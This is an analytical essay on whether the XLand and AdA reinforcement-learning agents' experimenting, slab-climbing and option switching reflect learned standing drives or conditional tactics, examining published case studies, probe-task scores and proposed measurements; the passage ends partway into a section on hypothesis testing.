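# Experimentation, Tool Use and Subgoal Switching in XLand Agents: Learned Drives or Conditional Tactics?

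## XLand, adaptive agents and what a learned drive would be

XLand is a simulated 3D world in which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained software agents on vast numbers of computer-generated games. The agents learn by reinforcement learning: they act and receive a score, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) reported that the agents had learned several behaviours that the reward did not specify. They pushed objects about until some arrangement met the goal, propped up a slab and climbed it, and abandoned one way of meeting a goal when a better one came into view. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) described a successor, the Adaptive Agent (AdA), which tries out combinations of objects in its first attempts at a task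 and does better in later ones, although its network no longer changes.

Experimenting, using tools and changing plans help with almost any purpose. An agent that does these things in many different games may have acquired something like a general drive to do them, or it may do them only when the game calls for it. A recording of a successful game can't distinguish the two, but a game where experimenting wastes time can, because an agent with a drive keeps experimenting while an agent with a conditional tactic stops. Designers who had watched only games where experimenting was useful would not have predicted that it would continue.

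### Reinforcement learning in brief

In this field, an agent is a program that receives observations and chooses actions. Its policy is the function that maps what it has observed so far to its next action. In XLand, a neural network computes the policy, and the network's weights, many millions of adjustable numbers, determine what the policy is. At each time step the environment gives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely in similar situations. Training tries to raise the total reward over an attempt, usually counting later rewards slightly less. The training distribution is the set of tasks that training draws from and how often each kind comes up. Since the weights respond mostly to reward earned on those tasks, a behaviour that increases reward on most of them tends to become common,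 whether or not anyone intended it.

After training, researchers freeze the agent's weights and test it on tasks they kept out of the training set. Some of these are hand-written probe tasks that each test how the agent handles one particular difficulty. Reward no longer changes the weights at this stage, so a trained agent need not receive it, and the first XLand agent did not.

### A task in the first XLand

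A task consists of a world, a game and any other players. The world is a walled rectangular arena of tiles and ramps on several levels, plus the starting position of everything in it. A program generates the arenas, and Stooke and colleagues estimate that there are more than 10¹⁶ different layouts of nine tiles by nine. The arena contains loose objects in three colours (black, purple and yellow) and four shapes (cube, sphere, pyramid and slab). They obey simulated physics, so a sphere on a slope will roll. Each player carries one of two gadgets. The freezing gadget fixes an object in place for five seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or another player for three seconds, after which the target reappears at its starting point.

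The game gives every player a goal, and the goal is a logical formula. Its smallest pieces are relations that are either true or false at a given moment, such as being near, on, seeing or holding, together with their negations, and they apply to objects, players and floors. Relations linked by "and" make up an option. Options linked by "or" make up the goal, so any one option suffices. If φᵢⱼ(s) is 1 when the j-th relation of option i holds in the state s, and 0 otherwise, the reward at that moment is

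r(s) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s).

The minimum is 1 only if every relation in the option holds, and the maximum is 1 as soon as one option is complete. The environment gives this reward at every step, and a game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of simulated time, so a player can earn at most 900. Players earn the most by satisfying the goal early and keeping it satisfied.

Take an example that Stooke and colleagues give. The agent's goal is

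hold(me, purple sphere) or hold(me, yellow sphere),

and one co-player has the same goal. Let the purple sphere be the nearer one. The agent sets off for it, and at step 100 the co-player snatches it and runs away. If the agent turns at once to the yellow sphere and has it in hand by step 200, it earns 1 on each step from 200 to 900, which makes 701. If it first spends 300 steps on a hopeless chase, it earns 401. Nothing in the reward mentions changing one's mind, yet a policy that does so at the right moment is 300 points better off. Change the world and the same goal asks for something else. Where walls hide the spheres on the way, the agent needs to remember the route. Where the only visible sphere lies out of reach on a higher floor, it may need to use some other object to get there. And if the co-player tags on sight, the best course may be to stay hidden or to tag first.

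At each step, the agent receives an image of the world from its own position, a reading of the forces on whatever it is holding, and its own goal. It does not receive the co-player's goal or the reward. (During training, a value estimate used by the learning algorithm receives the last step's reward, but the policy does not.) To find out whether the black cube is near enough to the purple one, the agent has to look. Experimenting therefore means arranging objects, inspecting the result and arranging them again, without a signal that marks success.

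### What XLand 2.0 adds

In the first XLand, the laws of the world are the same in every game. Bauer and colleagues kept the worlds, goals and co-players but made the laws vary through what they call production rules. Each rule has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, and a list of new objects, such as a purple cube. When the condition is met, the simulator replaces the objects in the condition with the listed ones. If the list is empty, the old objects disappear. One game can have several rules.

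The designers can also hide the rules in three ways. They can mask a whole rule, so that the agent sees only that a rule exists. They can mask one object wherever it occurs in the rules. Or they can mask the relation, so that the agent sees that the yellow sphere and the black cube do something together, but not whether they must touch, be near each other or have some other relation.

Time is also divided differently, into trials and episodes. A trial is a single attempt at a task and lasts 10 to 40 seconds, or 75 to 300 of the agent's time steps. An episode is a run of trials at the same task, from one to six in AdA's main training. Between trials the simulator resets the world to its starting state, except for the direction the agent faces, but the agent keeps its memory until the episode ends. Training on a great many tasks of this form is called meta-reinforcement learning: the weights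 come to encode a way of learning a new task from experience, so the trained agent can adapt with its weights frozen. Unlike its predecessor, AdA receives the previous step's reward as an input. It also receives the text of any rule that the designers leave visible. Later work still uses this format, including the experiments in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which run on XLand-MiniGrid, a small grid version in which the agent is told neither the rules nor the goal in advance.

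In a made-up task with hidden rules, the goal is to hold a purple cube, but the arena contains only a yellow sphere, a black cube and a black pyramid. One rule turns the sphere and the black cube into a purple cube when they come near each other. Another makes the sphere and the pyramid vanish when they come near each other. If the agent could read these rules, it would have nothing to find out. In every trial it would carry the sphere to the black cube and pick up the purple cube.

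If the rules are hidden and either partner is equally likely to be the right one, the agent succeeds half the time in a single trial whatever it picks, since a wrong choice destroys the sphere. Over two trials, it succeeds with probability ½ in the first and, if it remembers what happened, with certainty in the second. Ignoring speed and counting only whether it gets the cube, that is 1.5 successes on average, against 1 for an agent that forgets everything between trials. The extra half is the value of information, the expected gain in later reward from learning something before acting. This value is zero when the agent can see the rules.

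### The behaviours claimed

Stooke and colleagues say that the 2021 agent experiments, in the sense that it moves objects around until it recognises a rewarding state. They also say that it uses simple tools, chiefly by making a ramp out of a slab and the freezing gadget, and that it switches options as the situation changes. DeepMind's summary, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), adds that the agent uses objects to block another player's view and to fetch other objects. The summary also calls the options "subgoals", which can mislead, because a subgoal is ordinarily a step on the way to a goal, whereas an XLand option is one of several ways of meeting the goal outright. In the case that gave rise to the claim about switching, the agent switches between options.

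Bauer and colleagues say that AdA's early trials show "structured hypothesis-driven exploration", meaning that it tries different pairs of objects until it finds the solution or reaches a dead end. They say that it then refines the solution on later trials, and that two copies of a version trained with co-players divide the labour between them. They list tool use among AdA's abilities in their conclusion, although AdA fails a probe task that human players solved, which requires using one object to move another.

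These descriptions come from the people who built the agents, and some are more confident than others. DeepMind says the behaviours "often appear to be accidental" but also that they occur consistently. Accidental behaviour would not normally be consistent, so this description leaves most of the important questions open.

### Tactics and drives

A behaviour is instrumental when it is useful as a means to a further goal and the agent does not value it for itself. For example, if the goal formula specifies being near a pyramid, then being near it is the goal and building a ramp to reach it is instrumental.

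A behaviour is task-neutral when the agent shows it across tasks, whatever the goal. DeepMind's description of experimentation as "widely applicable to many tasks" is close to this, but it concerns whether the behaviour would be useful, not whether the agent shows it. An agent might show a widely useful behaviour in only a few games, or show a useless one, such as walking in circles, in all of them.

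A conditional tactic is a behaviour that the agent shows only in situations where it serves the current goal, whereas a standing drive is a behaviour that the agent tends to show even where it does not. "Drive" here means a pattern of behaviour and does not imply an urge or a feeling.

The purple-cube task separates a conditional tactic from a standing drive. If an agent tests pairs of objects when the rules are hidden but goes straight to the black cube when it can read them, its testing is a conditional tactic. If another agent does the same under hidden rules but still sometimes carries the sphere to the pyramid to see what happens when the rules are in view, its testing is a standing drive. Each time it does so, it loses the sphere and the trial, so doing this in one of two trials leaves it with one success instead of two. Nobody could tell the two agents apart from hidden-rule tasks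 alone.

If almost every training task hides its rules, the second agent's habit lowers its total reward very little, so training does little to remove it. The two agents earn nearly the same reward and would behave differently only on tasks they seldom or never met in training. A good score on the training tasks, or on held-out tasks of the same sort, is therefore weak evidence for either description.

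An agent might keep testing under visible rules because its network never learned to use the rule text, which would be incompetence rather than a drive. To make a case for a drive, a researcher has to show that the agent can act on the rules when something depends on them, and that it tests anyway.

Testing across many games doesn't show that an agent has a drive to test. The first agent tests whenever rules are hidden, whether the goal is to hold a purple cube or to stand near a yellow pyramid. Its testing is task-neutral across these games but is still only a tactic. The thesis of instrumental convergence, the best-known argument for expecting general drives in capable agents, can obscure this because it starts from the observation that the same means are useful for many different goals. That usefulness could produce either a drive to test or a tactic of testing when rules are hidden.

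### Four questions and three readings

The same four questions apply to every piece of evidence about these behaviours, whether a video, a score or a training record.

1. Did a designer select the behaviour? Nobody has to name a behaviour in order to select it. A designer can pay for something close to it, pick training tasks that only agents with the behaviour can solve, or build part of it into the network. Stooke and colleagues, for example, gave their agent a module that estimates the value of each option separately and compares it with the value of the whole goal.
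2. Is it task-neutral? To find out, a researcher has to vary the goal and leave the circumstances alone.
3. Is it instrumental? Here the goal stays fixed and the researcher takes the usefulness away, for instance by revealing the rules or by adding a ramp where the agent would otherwise have to build one.
4. Does it persist? The behaviour may fade, or carry on, when the agent leaves the conditions under which it learned: longer episodes, unfamiliar worlds, a goal that changes halfway through, further training on something else.

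The answers can vary independently. A behaviour may be instrumental for the agent even if a designer deliberately selected it, and one that nobody selected may disappear as soon as conditions change.

One reading of the XLand reports is that training on so many tasks has given the agents standing drives, such as a tendency to experiment whatever the goal, even when doing so reduces their reward. Another is that the agents have learned a set of conditional tactics and some skill in telling when each is useful. An agent of this second kind would stop testing once it had nothing left to learn, and would not build a ramp where it could use an existing staircase.

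The third reading is that the behaviour is an artefact, either of the training set-up or of how examples were chosen. For its first two generations, the 2021 agent earned reward every time its goal changed from unmet to met or back again, and an agent rewarded for disturbing things may well keep doing so. Alternatively, among thousands of games, an agent throwing slabs at random will sometimes land one against a ledge, and a recording of that game will appear to show tool use. Different readings may be right for different behaviours, since option switching might depend heavily on the network's design while experimentation over repeated trials might not depend on it at all.

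## What the first XLand agent did on hand-written test tasks

Stooke and colleagues wrote 42 probe tasks. Some are familiar games, such as hide and seek or capture the flag, and others are physical problems, such as reaching an object on the far side of a gap. The fifth and final generation of the agent averaged 585 of a possible 900 points and never scored on six of the tasks. The paper's better-known claim, that the agent scores on every task a human can solve, is about a separate set of 11,746 test tasks generated by a program.

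Much of the reporting on the hand-written tasks describes typical play. In one task the agent earns reward as long as it isn't holding a sphere and the sphere isn't touching the floor at the bottom of a slope. The fourth-generation agent lifted the sphere, dropped it and scored during the fall. The fifth-generation agent threw it up the slope, blocked it with its body and often wedged it against a wall, after which it could stand still and collect reward until the end. In a kind of rock-paper-scissors with coloured spheres, the fifth-generation agent stole the yellow sphere from an opponent that wanted only that one. It made no particular effort to get the purple sphere, which would have beaten the yellow.

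The evidence for option switching, tool use and experimentation is narrower and comes mainly from three individual games, which Stooke and colleagues describe almost second by second.

### Switching options

In the first game, the goal has three options, and the two that matter are putting the black pyramid on the orange floor and putting it near the yellow sphere. At the start, the agent sees the pyramid and the orange floor but no yellow sphere. About 2.5 seconds in, around step 19 of 900, a yellow sphere comes into view. The agent carries the pyramid to the sphere instead of going to the orange floor.

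One part of the network makes this choice easier to follow. For every goal, a goal-attention module computes v₀, an estimate of the reward still to come under the whole goal, and v₁, v₂ and so on, the reward to come if the agent pursued only the first option, or only the second, until the game ended. For an ideal player the value of the whole goal g can't be lower than the value of any one option gᵢ, because the player could always pick the best option and ignore the rest:

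V*(g) ≥ maxᵢ V*(gᵢ).

Training penalises the network when its estimates break this rule, and the trained agent keeps to it about 90% of the time on goals with several options. When an option looks better than the whole goal, the module moves the network's internal state towards the state it would have if that option were the only goal. The size of the move depends on the weights given to the state for the whole goal and the state for each option, which are proportional to exp(vᵢ/0.1). A lead of 0.1 on the network's internal scale gives one state 2.7 times the weight of another, and a lead of 0.5 gives it about 150 times the weight.

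At the start of the pyramid game, v₀ was closest to the estimate for the orange floor. When the sphere appeared, the estimate for the sphere option rose steeply, and v₀ rose with it. These estimates feed into the policy, so they help determine the agent's next action. Stooke and colleagues see in them a hint of "intentional decisions" about which option to satisfy.

The hint is weaker than it looks, because the module's designers built it to compare options. The game is one instance of the module working as intended, and it doesn't show how often the agent switches when it should, or whether it ever switches when it shouldn't. It is also unclear how much the agent had to abandon. After 2.5 seconds it had hardly had time to commit to the orange floor, and the evidence that it was pursuing that option at all is the value curve. An agent that simply heads for whatever relevant object has just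 come into view would have produced much the same recording. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to put the sphere farther away than the orange floor and see whether the agent still went for it.

### Climbing a slab

The second game is harder. The goal is to be near a purple pyramid on a raised floor with no ramp up to it. The agent first moves around a red block, apparently looking for a way up, and then starts throwing objects about. About five seconds into the game, a slab it has thrown comes to rest partly on the upper floor. The agent uses its freezing gadget, which holds the slab in place for five seconds, and walks up the slab to the pyramid.

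Stooke and colleagues offer two readings of the throwing. The agent may have been looking for a ramp underneath the objects, or it may have acquired a habit of stirring up its surroundings when it doesn't know what to do, which they describe as increasing the entropy, or disorder, of the environment. They don't choose between the two, and the recording doesn't favor either, but the readings imply different behavior. An agent searching for a hidden ramp should move only objects large enough to hide one, then look where they stood. An agent with a habit of stirring should throw whatever is to hand in any game where it is stuck, including games where throwing couldn't help. Such a habit would be close to a standing drive, although being stuck would still trigger it. The early reward for every change in whether the goal was met, which Stooke and colleagues call self reward-play, may have encouraged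 this habit.

On either reading, the agent did not throw the slab in order to make a ramp. Any skill in the episode came afterwards, when the agent froze the slab at the right moment and walked up it. The freeze is some evidence of skill, because an agent that only scattered objects would have let the slab slide off again, unless it also had a habit of freezing things. Nobody reports how often the agent uses the gadget when freezing is of no use.

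The problem itself was new to the agent. The program that generates training worlds joins floor tiles and ramps according to rules about which pieces can go next to each other, keeps the largest connected stretch of floor as the playable area, and places players and objects only there. So at the start of a training game, the agent can always walk to whatever it needs. Stooke and colleagues conclude that training can't have produced a starting position like the one in this game.

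Their conclusion holds only for the start of a game. Later, a player might throw an object to a place where nobody can walk, and then a makeshift ramp would help. It could also help where an ordinary ramp exists but is far away, because a player that satisfies its goal sooner collects reward for more steps. Nobody counted how often such things happened in training. The new part was combining two familiar skills: walking up ramps, which are common in the worlds, and using the freezing gadget to stop a rolling sphere.

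The goal language could help to show how much the agent knows about slabs, because the 212 relations from which XLand builds its goals involve cubes, spheres and pyramids but never slabs. No training game can have rewarded the agent directly for holding or placing a slab, so it learned about them either because they were useful for something else or because it handles every object alike. In the generated test worlds, three of the twelve objects are slabs. If the agent reaches for slabs much more than a quarter of the time when the way up is missing, but not when there is a ramp, it has learned what they are good for. If the proportion stays near a quarter, the slab in the recording was probably just the object that happened to land in a useful position.

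### Arranging three cubes

The third game takes place in a big open room with three cubes in reach. The agent's goal is to have the black and yellow cubes each near the purple one but not near each other. "Near" means within a metre, and the player is 1.65 metres tall. The obvious solution is a row with the purple cube in the middle and the other two more than a metre apart.

The agent begins by bringing all three cubes together. At about ten seconds it looks at the arrangement, in which the black and yellow cubes are too close together, and moves the cubes again. It repeats this for several dozen seconds. At about 50 seconds it reaches an arrangement that satisfies the goal, looks at it, and stops. If it leaves the cubes there for the remaining 70 seconds, it earns about 525 of the 900 points.

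The puzzle has three relations that can each be true or false, and one of the eight combinations earns reward. In the physical room, the positions that produce this combination make up far less than an eighth of all the positions the cubes can take, which Stooke and colleagues give as the reason the task is hard. The agent also gets no signal when it earns reward, so it has to see for itself that an arrangement is right.

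Whether this counts as experimentation depends on how the agent chooses each new arrangement. Stooke and colleagues speak of "directed exploration" in their introduction, but in the case study they write that the agent seems confused at first and "stumbles upon" the solution. A directed search would use what went wrong. For example, if the black and yellow objects were too close, the agent would move one of them and leave the purple cube alone. An undirected search would shuffle all three and check again. Both would eventually succeed, but 40 seconds of repeated reshuffling for a problem with three objects looks more like undirected search, though one game is limited evidence.

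The agent also has less to discover here than the word "experiment" suggests. It can read the whole goal and see all the cubes, and no hidden rule governs what they do, but it lacks a plan for getting from the formula to a layout. Stooke and colleagues propose that trying things out "could be a general heuristic fallback behaviour" for situations in which the agent can't work out the answer directly, and they are right to hedge. The proposal would also apply to the thrown slab, since in both games the agent disturbs objects while it has no better idea and changes its behaviour when the scene looks right.

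### Reading the agent's internal state

In the cube and slab games the goal has only one option, so the module has nothing to choose between and the value curve is the network's running estimate of future reward. The estimate in these plots doesn't receive the reward as an input, so a rise in the curve reflects what the agent has seen, not a leaked signal of success.

In the slab game, the agent's estimate climbs quickly once it has the purple pyramid in front of it and the frozen slab leading up to it. Stooke and colleagues take this to suggest that the agent "understands that it has found a solution". But the pyramid and the slab came into view at the same time. In training, the agent could always reach a target that it could see at the start, so the sight of the pyramid may have been enough to raise the estimate, even without the slab. One could test this by showing the network the same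 view with the slab erased and comparing the two estimates.

Beside each curve, Stooke and colleagues print a small disc showing a self-organising map, or Kohonen network, of the activity in the agent's network. The map has 900 units on a grid, trained on 180,000 moments from games on test tasks so that neighbouring units stand for similar patterns of activity. As a new game goes on, the map lights up most where the stored patterns resemble the current activity. To interpret the regions, they looked up what was happening in the game at the moments belonging to each unit, for example whether the agent was holding something or whether its goal was met. They count a property as represented if they can read it off the map with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers when the property is present and the share when it is absent, so guessing scores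 50%.

This test shows that an observer could extract from the network's activity, though imperfectly, whether the goal is currently met. The result matters because the agent never receives its reward. It also removes one objection to the cube game, since the network does carry the information it would need to stop at the right moment. Showing that the policy uses this information would require changing the activity and watching what the agent does.

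Stooke and colleagues could read off from the maps the state of the relations in the option the agent was pursuing, but not the state of all the relations in the goal. The agent seems to keep track of only the relations in its current option. If so, it might well switch to a new option when a yellow sphere appears in front of it, but fail to notice that an option it dropped earlier has become easy.

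In these maps, the lit pattern ten seconds into the slab game looks very much like the one at the end of the pyramid game. Stooke and colleagues say they recognise it as the pattern of an agent in a "content state". A more cautious description is that the network's activity resembles its activity when a goal has been met. The word "content" also suggests that the agent is satisfied and therefore stops, which a resemblance between maps doesn't show.

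The cube game counts against that addition. Stooke and colleagues note that when the agent reaches the rewarded arrangement, it stops shuffling even though its internal state and value estimate suggest it is "still clearly not content". DeepMind's summary instead says that the agent stops when it recognises the correct state. Both descriptions can be true only if the agent can recognise success without showing the content pattern, in which case the pattern is a poor sign of recognition. Otherwise the agent stopped for some other reason. It may have been satisfied with any arrangement of roughly that shape, or run out of things to try. The value estimate is also odd, since an agent that holds a rewarded position with 70 seconds left should expect a lot of reward. Either the network failed to register what it had achieved or it didn't expect the achievement to last.

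### A score of zero for climbing

Tool use is the most surprising of the three claims, because training never started the agent below a floor it couldn't reach. A result in the paper also seems to contradict the claim. Stooke and colleagues list the 42 tasks and mark those on which the agent ever reached a rewarded state. According to this list, it never did so on "Tool Use Climb 1", where it must use objects to reach the target on a higher floor. It scored at least once on "Tool Use Gap 1", where a gap in the floor separates it from the object, but never on "Tool Use Gap 2", where the gap is wider. Agents that fall into such a gap stay there.

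Apart from the case study, DeepMind published three clips of agents using objects to reach a purple pyramid in the same hand-written task, each time in a different way. The summary containing the clips also has a bar chart labelled "Tool use", in which the scores at three points in training appear to be above zero. It is unclear whether the clips were cherry-picked and, if so, from how many attempts.

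The zero may be a misprint. The chart would support that if its label referred to the climbing task, but the label could equally refer to Gap 1, where a score above zero is unsurprising.

Another answer is that Climb 1 may have required several ramps. Stooke and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that the agent built a ramp in some tasks but failed in tasks that required several ramps, one after another, to get up several floors. Their short description of Climb 1 mentions only a single higher floor, which fits the case study better. But the list, which they present as complete, has just one climbing task. That task can't be both the game in which the agent succeeded and the games with several ramps in which it failed, so the list leaves out something described in the text either way.

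A third possibility is that the clip and the list are both correct, because the agent succeeds only occasionally. As a made-up example, suppose it gets up the ledge in one game out of a hundred. Recording 200 games would give an 87% chance of catching at least one success (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87), and a clip of that success would look the same as a clip of an agent that succeeds every time. Scoring the same agent over only ten games would give a 90% chance of seeing no successes. The list doesn't give the number of attempts behind its marks, and even ten failures in ten attempts can't rule out a success rate as high as one in four.

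Nobody told the agent to use tools. The phrase "must use the objects" is a description for human readers. The goal formula in the case study requires only that the agent be near the purple pyramid, and has no term for tools or climbing.

I can't say much about the conflict without the attempt counts, but the second and third answers are compatible. The agent sometimes gets up one ledge, at a rate nobody has published, and doesn't manage several. Its failure with several ramps is evidence against reliable skill. If the second ramp were as easy as the first, an agent that built one nine times out of ten would build two in a row about eight times out of ten, while an agent that succeeded one time in a hundred would do so once in ten thousand games. But the second ramp may well be harder, because the agent must have a suitable object with it on the middle floor and the first slab comes loose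 after five seconds, so even a competent climber might fail for lack of materials.

### What would turn a clip into a measurement

A clip shows that a behaviour can occur. Here, the agent climbed a slab onto a ledge, which is informative because it never met such a ledge at the start of a training game. One genuine recording is enough to establish this. Three more clips make a one-off accident less likely, though not by much when nobody knows how many games went unrecorded. Clips can't show how often the behaviour occurs. They also can't show its cause, because a lucky throw, a habit of moving objects around and a plan to build a ramp may all produce the same few seconds of video.

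Measuring the agent's success rate on a ledge task would have taken little computing. For hide and seek, Stooke and colleagues took 13 versions of the agent saved at successive stages of training and played every version against every other and itself, running each of the 169 pairings on 1,000 different worlds. Running the same 13 versions 1,000 times each on a ledge task would take 13,000 games, or 11.7 million steps. That is about four minutes of computing at the 50,000 steps a second that their hardware handled for each agent in training. If the success rate climbed steadily from stage to stage, the result would be hard to attribute to luck.

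A rate still needs a baseline. An agent that acts at random gives the lowest one. A program that throws random objects and freezes whatever touches a ledge gives a better one, because it does these things without judging when they help. If the trained agent does no better than this program, there is no reason to speak of tool use. Finding the cause of the behaviour requires changing the task while keeping the goal the same. Besides adding a staircase, one could make the ledge too high for any slab. An agent that uses slabs as a conditional tactic should then throw for a while and give up, whereas one that throws objects out of habit would carry on. If the agent has the tagging gadget instead of the freezing one, slabs are much less useful, so it should use them less if using them is a tactic.

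Changing the goal would test whether the agent recognises success with the cubes. The room and the three cubes would stay the same, but the goal would now require the yellow cube in the middle. If the agent recognises success, it should pass over the row where it stopped before and stop only at the new one. If it stops at any tidy row, it will stop at the wrong one about as often as at the right one.

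## How the later agent experiments over repeated trials

The 2021 case studies did not include success rates. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports the later agent AdA's scores on more than a thousand unfamiliar tasks and compares AdA with an agent that had only one attempt at each task in training. We can use these figures to examine how exploring hurts AdA as well as how it helps.

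### Scores from one trial to thirteen

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 tasks from the same generator that made the training tasks, but with new arenas and new combinations of goal and rules. They also wrote 30 single-player probe tasks. On each task AdA played episodes of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 trials, and only the reward from the last trial counted. If AdA learns from early trials, its last-trial reward should rise as episodes get longer. Episodes of 8 and 13 trials were longer than any in its training.

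Raw rewards aren't comparable between tasks, because some goals take longer to reach than others. Bauer and colleagues therefore trained a copy of AdA further on the test tasks, took its best last-trial reward on each one, and divided AdA's reward by that. A score of 1 means that AdA did as well as this copy, which may have missed a better solution.

Extra trials raised AdA's score on over 80% of the generated tasks, with the largest gain between one trial and two. The conference version of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* adds that, with a single trial, AdA earned some reward on 88% of the tasks and scored above 0.8 on 40%. With 13 trials, it scored above 0.8 on 72%. The 20th-percentile score, which AdA equals or beats on four tasks out of five, rose from 0.04 to 0.61. These gains are unlikely to be luck, because the team averaged 50 runs for every task and episode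 length.

A rising score is still weak evidence of experimenting. The arena is the same in every trial, so an agent can improve just by remembering where things are. Five of the 30 probe tasks have no production rules, and in one of them, "Navigation: find the cube", the player only has to find and remember a winding path. AdA's gains on the generated tasks must be a mix of learning the rules and learning the layout, and Bauer and colleagues don't separate the two. Comparing tasks with visible and hidden rules would help, because any gain on tasks with visible rules has to come from something other than discovering the rules.

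### The comparison with people

One hundred people played the 30 probe tasks after 23 practice tasks. Because people remember earlier episodes, each player attempted a given task at only one episode length, from one to eight trials. About 19 players completed each task at each length. Players could read the goal and any visible rules for as long as they liked before a trial, and they saw the task at 800 by 600 pixels, while AdA saw it at 96 by 72.

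Median scores rose with more trials for both AdA and the human players. AdA's scores improved at least as steeply as the players', especially over the first few trials, which is the basis for the claim that it adapts on a human timescale. However, the players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. Bauer and colleagues drew a second graph that divides each group's results by that group's maximum. This corrects for a constant handicap but also removes any real difference in skill, so the second graph compares only how quickly each group approaches its maximum. Lag may also have slowed the players' learning, since a player who drops an object because the picture froze has wasted a test.

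The comparison is good evidence that AdA, like people, improves within a few trials. It is weak evidence about which of them is better, and it provides no evidence about whether they use the same method. AdA and people also failed on different tasks. AdA solved a version of "Small workstation", in which the player has to assemble eight objects on a plateau without knocking any off. People did not solve it, probably because it requires fine control.

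### Wrong Pair Disappears

The probe task that Bauer and colleagues describe in most detail works like the purple-cube example. The player has to hold a black cube that isn't in the arena at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. The arena also has one-way drops and limited views, so fetching an object can take most of a trial.

In the published example, AdA tries out objects in the first trial and scores 0. After 20 seconds the simulator resets the world. AdA makes the cube in the second trial and scores 13. In the third it takes a shorter route and scores 16. Most of the improvement came from finding out how to make the cube. If the simulator gives one point per time step, as in the first XLand, 16 points amount to about two seconds of holding the cube, and the shorter route saved less than half a second.

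Here too, a wrong combination can lose the agent the whole trial, leaving it with only the memory of its mistake. The generator also puts dead ends into the training tasks, so AdA had met this kind of dead end before, but not this one. On Wrong Pair Disappears, its average last-trial reward over many runs rises with the number of trials, and with eight trials it comes close to that of the specialised copy.

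### What exploring costs when there is only one trial

The result most relevant to drives comes from a control agent. Bauer and colleagues trained it in the same way as AdA, but with only one trial per episode, so nothing it learned could help it in a later trial. AdA's training had rewarded it for learning things that would help in later trials. If that had left AdA with a habit of exploring that it couldn't drop, it should do worse than the control when both get a single trial. AdA did just as well across the 1,000 tasks, so whatever exploring it does in a first trial didn't measurably reduce its performance.

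AdA can tell when it has only one trial, because its inputs include the number of trials remaining (up to five), a flag for more than five, and the time until the last trial begins. The equal scores might therefore mean that AdA stops exploring when it has no later trial to benefit from, which would be a clear conditional tactic. Bauer and colleagues tested this by comparing AdA's first-trial scores in one-trial and eight-trial episodes. An agent that explores more when it has more time ahead should score lower in the first of eight trials. The two sets of scores were almost identical, so AdA does not seem to use the trial count in any way that affects its reward.

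The simplest explanation is that the same action is usually best for both exploring and earning in a first trial. When the rules are hidden, trying a likely pair is the best way both to get the cube now and to learn for later trials. In some tasks these goals would conflict, and the best first move would depend on the number of trials. For example, suppose one object is worth 5 points in every trial, while another has a one-third chance of being worth 12 points in every trial and is otherwise worth nothing. With one trial, the safe object is better because the risky one averages only 4 points. With eight trials, an agent that tests the risky object first and then sticks with the better one averages about 55 points, against 40 for always choosing the safe object.

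In its first trials, AdA shows no sign of giving up reward to gain information. Bauer and colleagues leave open whether the generated tasks rarely offer that trade-off or AdA fails to make it when it should. They add that training may have discouraged such behaviour, since AdA learned from the reward in every trial and later reward counted for less.

The control also cannot detect a habit that both agents share. The single-trial agent probably experiments too, because a harmless wrong pair leaves time to try another before the trial ends. Equal scores show only that training on repeated trials added no score-lowering habits beyond those from single-trial training.

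A drive to experiment would show up in tasks where testing can't help, and the probe set already contains some. In "Don't act", the player earns reward from the first moment and loses it for good by touching either of the two objects in the arena. AdA can track its reward, so it has the information it needs to leave the objects alone, whereas an agent with a drive to handle objects would touch one in the first trial. "Irreversible production", which has several dead ends, comes in a hidden version and in one where the player can read every rule. An agent that tests only when it needs to should avoid the dead ends in the readable version. Bauer and colleagues plot the reward for every probe task, but they don't discuss these tasks in terms of unnecessary testing or count how often AdA triggers a dead end.

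### Exploring after a demonstration

Another experiment comes closer to distinguishing a tactic from a drive. The specialised copy controls the avatar during the first trial while AdA receives the observations, and AdA then takes over. In a task where the player must bring together two objects of the same colour, AdA tries various objects if it has not seen a demonstration. If it has seen one, it triggers the right rule immediately and gets a perfect score. Only what AdA has already seen differs between the two cases, since the goal and the arena are the same. A strong drive to test would have led AdA to try other objects anyway, but a perfect score leaves almost no time for that.

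When the solution needs three or more rules, AdA tends to remember only some of them and keeps exploring. This also fits a conditional tactic, since AdA still has something to find out. But the condition may be simpler, with AdA repeating whatever its memory records as successful and exploring only when it has no success to repeat. A demonstration of only failures would help distinguish these explanations. An agent that reasons about the rules should avoid the failed pairs, while an agent that only copies successes should explore as if it had seen nothing.

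The same experiments revealed one habit that does not depend on the goal. Two tasks are identical except that the player must reach a yellow cube on the right in one and a black cube on the left in the other. With few trials, AdA does worse when the goal is the yellow cube, because it tends to go to the black one, which is a dead end. Bauer and colleagues suggest that it acquired a preference for black cubes or for going left. A single demonstration was enough to overcome this small standing tendency. Training of this kind can therefore leave behind habits that do not depend on the goal, but it hasn't been shown that experimenting is one of them.

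### Where the experimenting runs out

AdA never solved "Spacer tool", though people did. The player must bring two objects close together by pushing them with a third, because lifting or touching either one destroys it. Bauer and colleagues say that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. The specialised copy also failed, even after extra training on the probe tasks, and a human demonstration in the first trial didn't help AdA.

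This failure shows that AdA experiments in a limited sense. It tries different objects, but in ways that worked in training, mostly by carrying them to each other. A person who sees an object vanish on contact can ask whether another kind of action would work. AdA seems to search among familiar actions, which didn't include the right one.

Agents trained on one to six trials kept improving up to 13 trials, about twice the longest episode in their training, and then levelled off. Bauer and colleagues trained another agent on up to 24 trials and gave it four times the effective memory, 7,200 time steps instead of 1,800. That agent did much better in late trials and could make use of episodes lasting more than half an hour. Extra memory without longer training episodes made no difference, so forgetting wasn't the only cause of the levelling off.

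The better late scores also show that improvement was still possible after 13 trials. An agent with a standing drive to experiment would probably keep experimenting for too long, whereas the original agent stopped benefiting too early. The scores don't show whether it had stopped testing or was still testing without using the results.

### Does AdA test hypotheses?

Bauer and colleagues call AdA's early behaviour hypothesis-driven. This implies that the agent uses earlier results to choose its next test, rather than just trying things. Counting its tests would be a first check of that claim.

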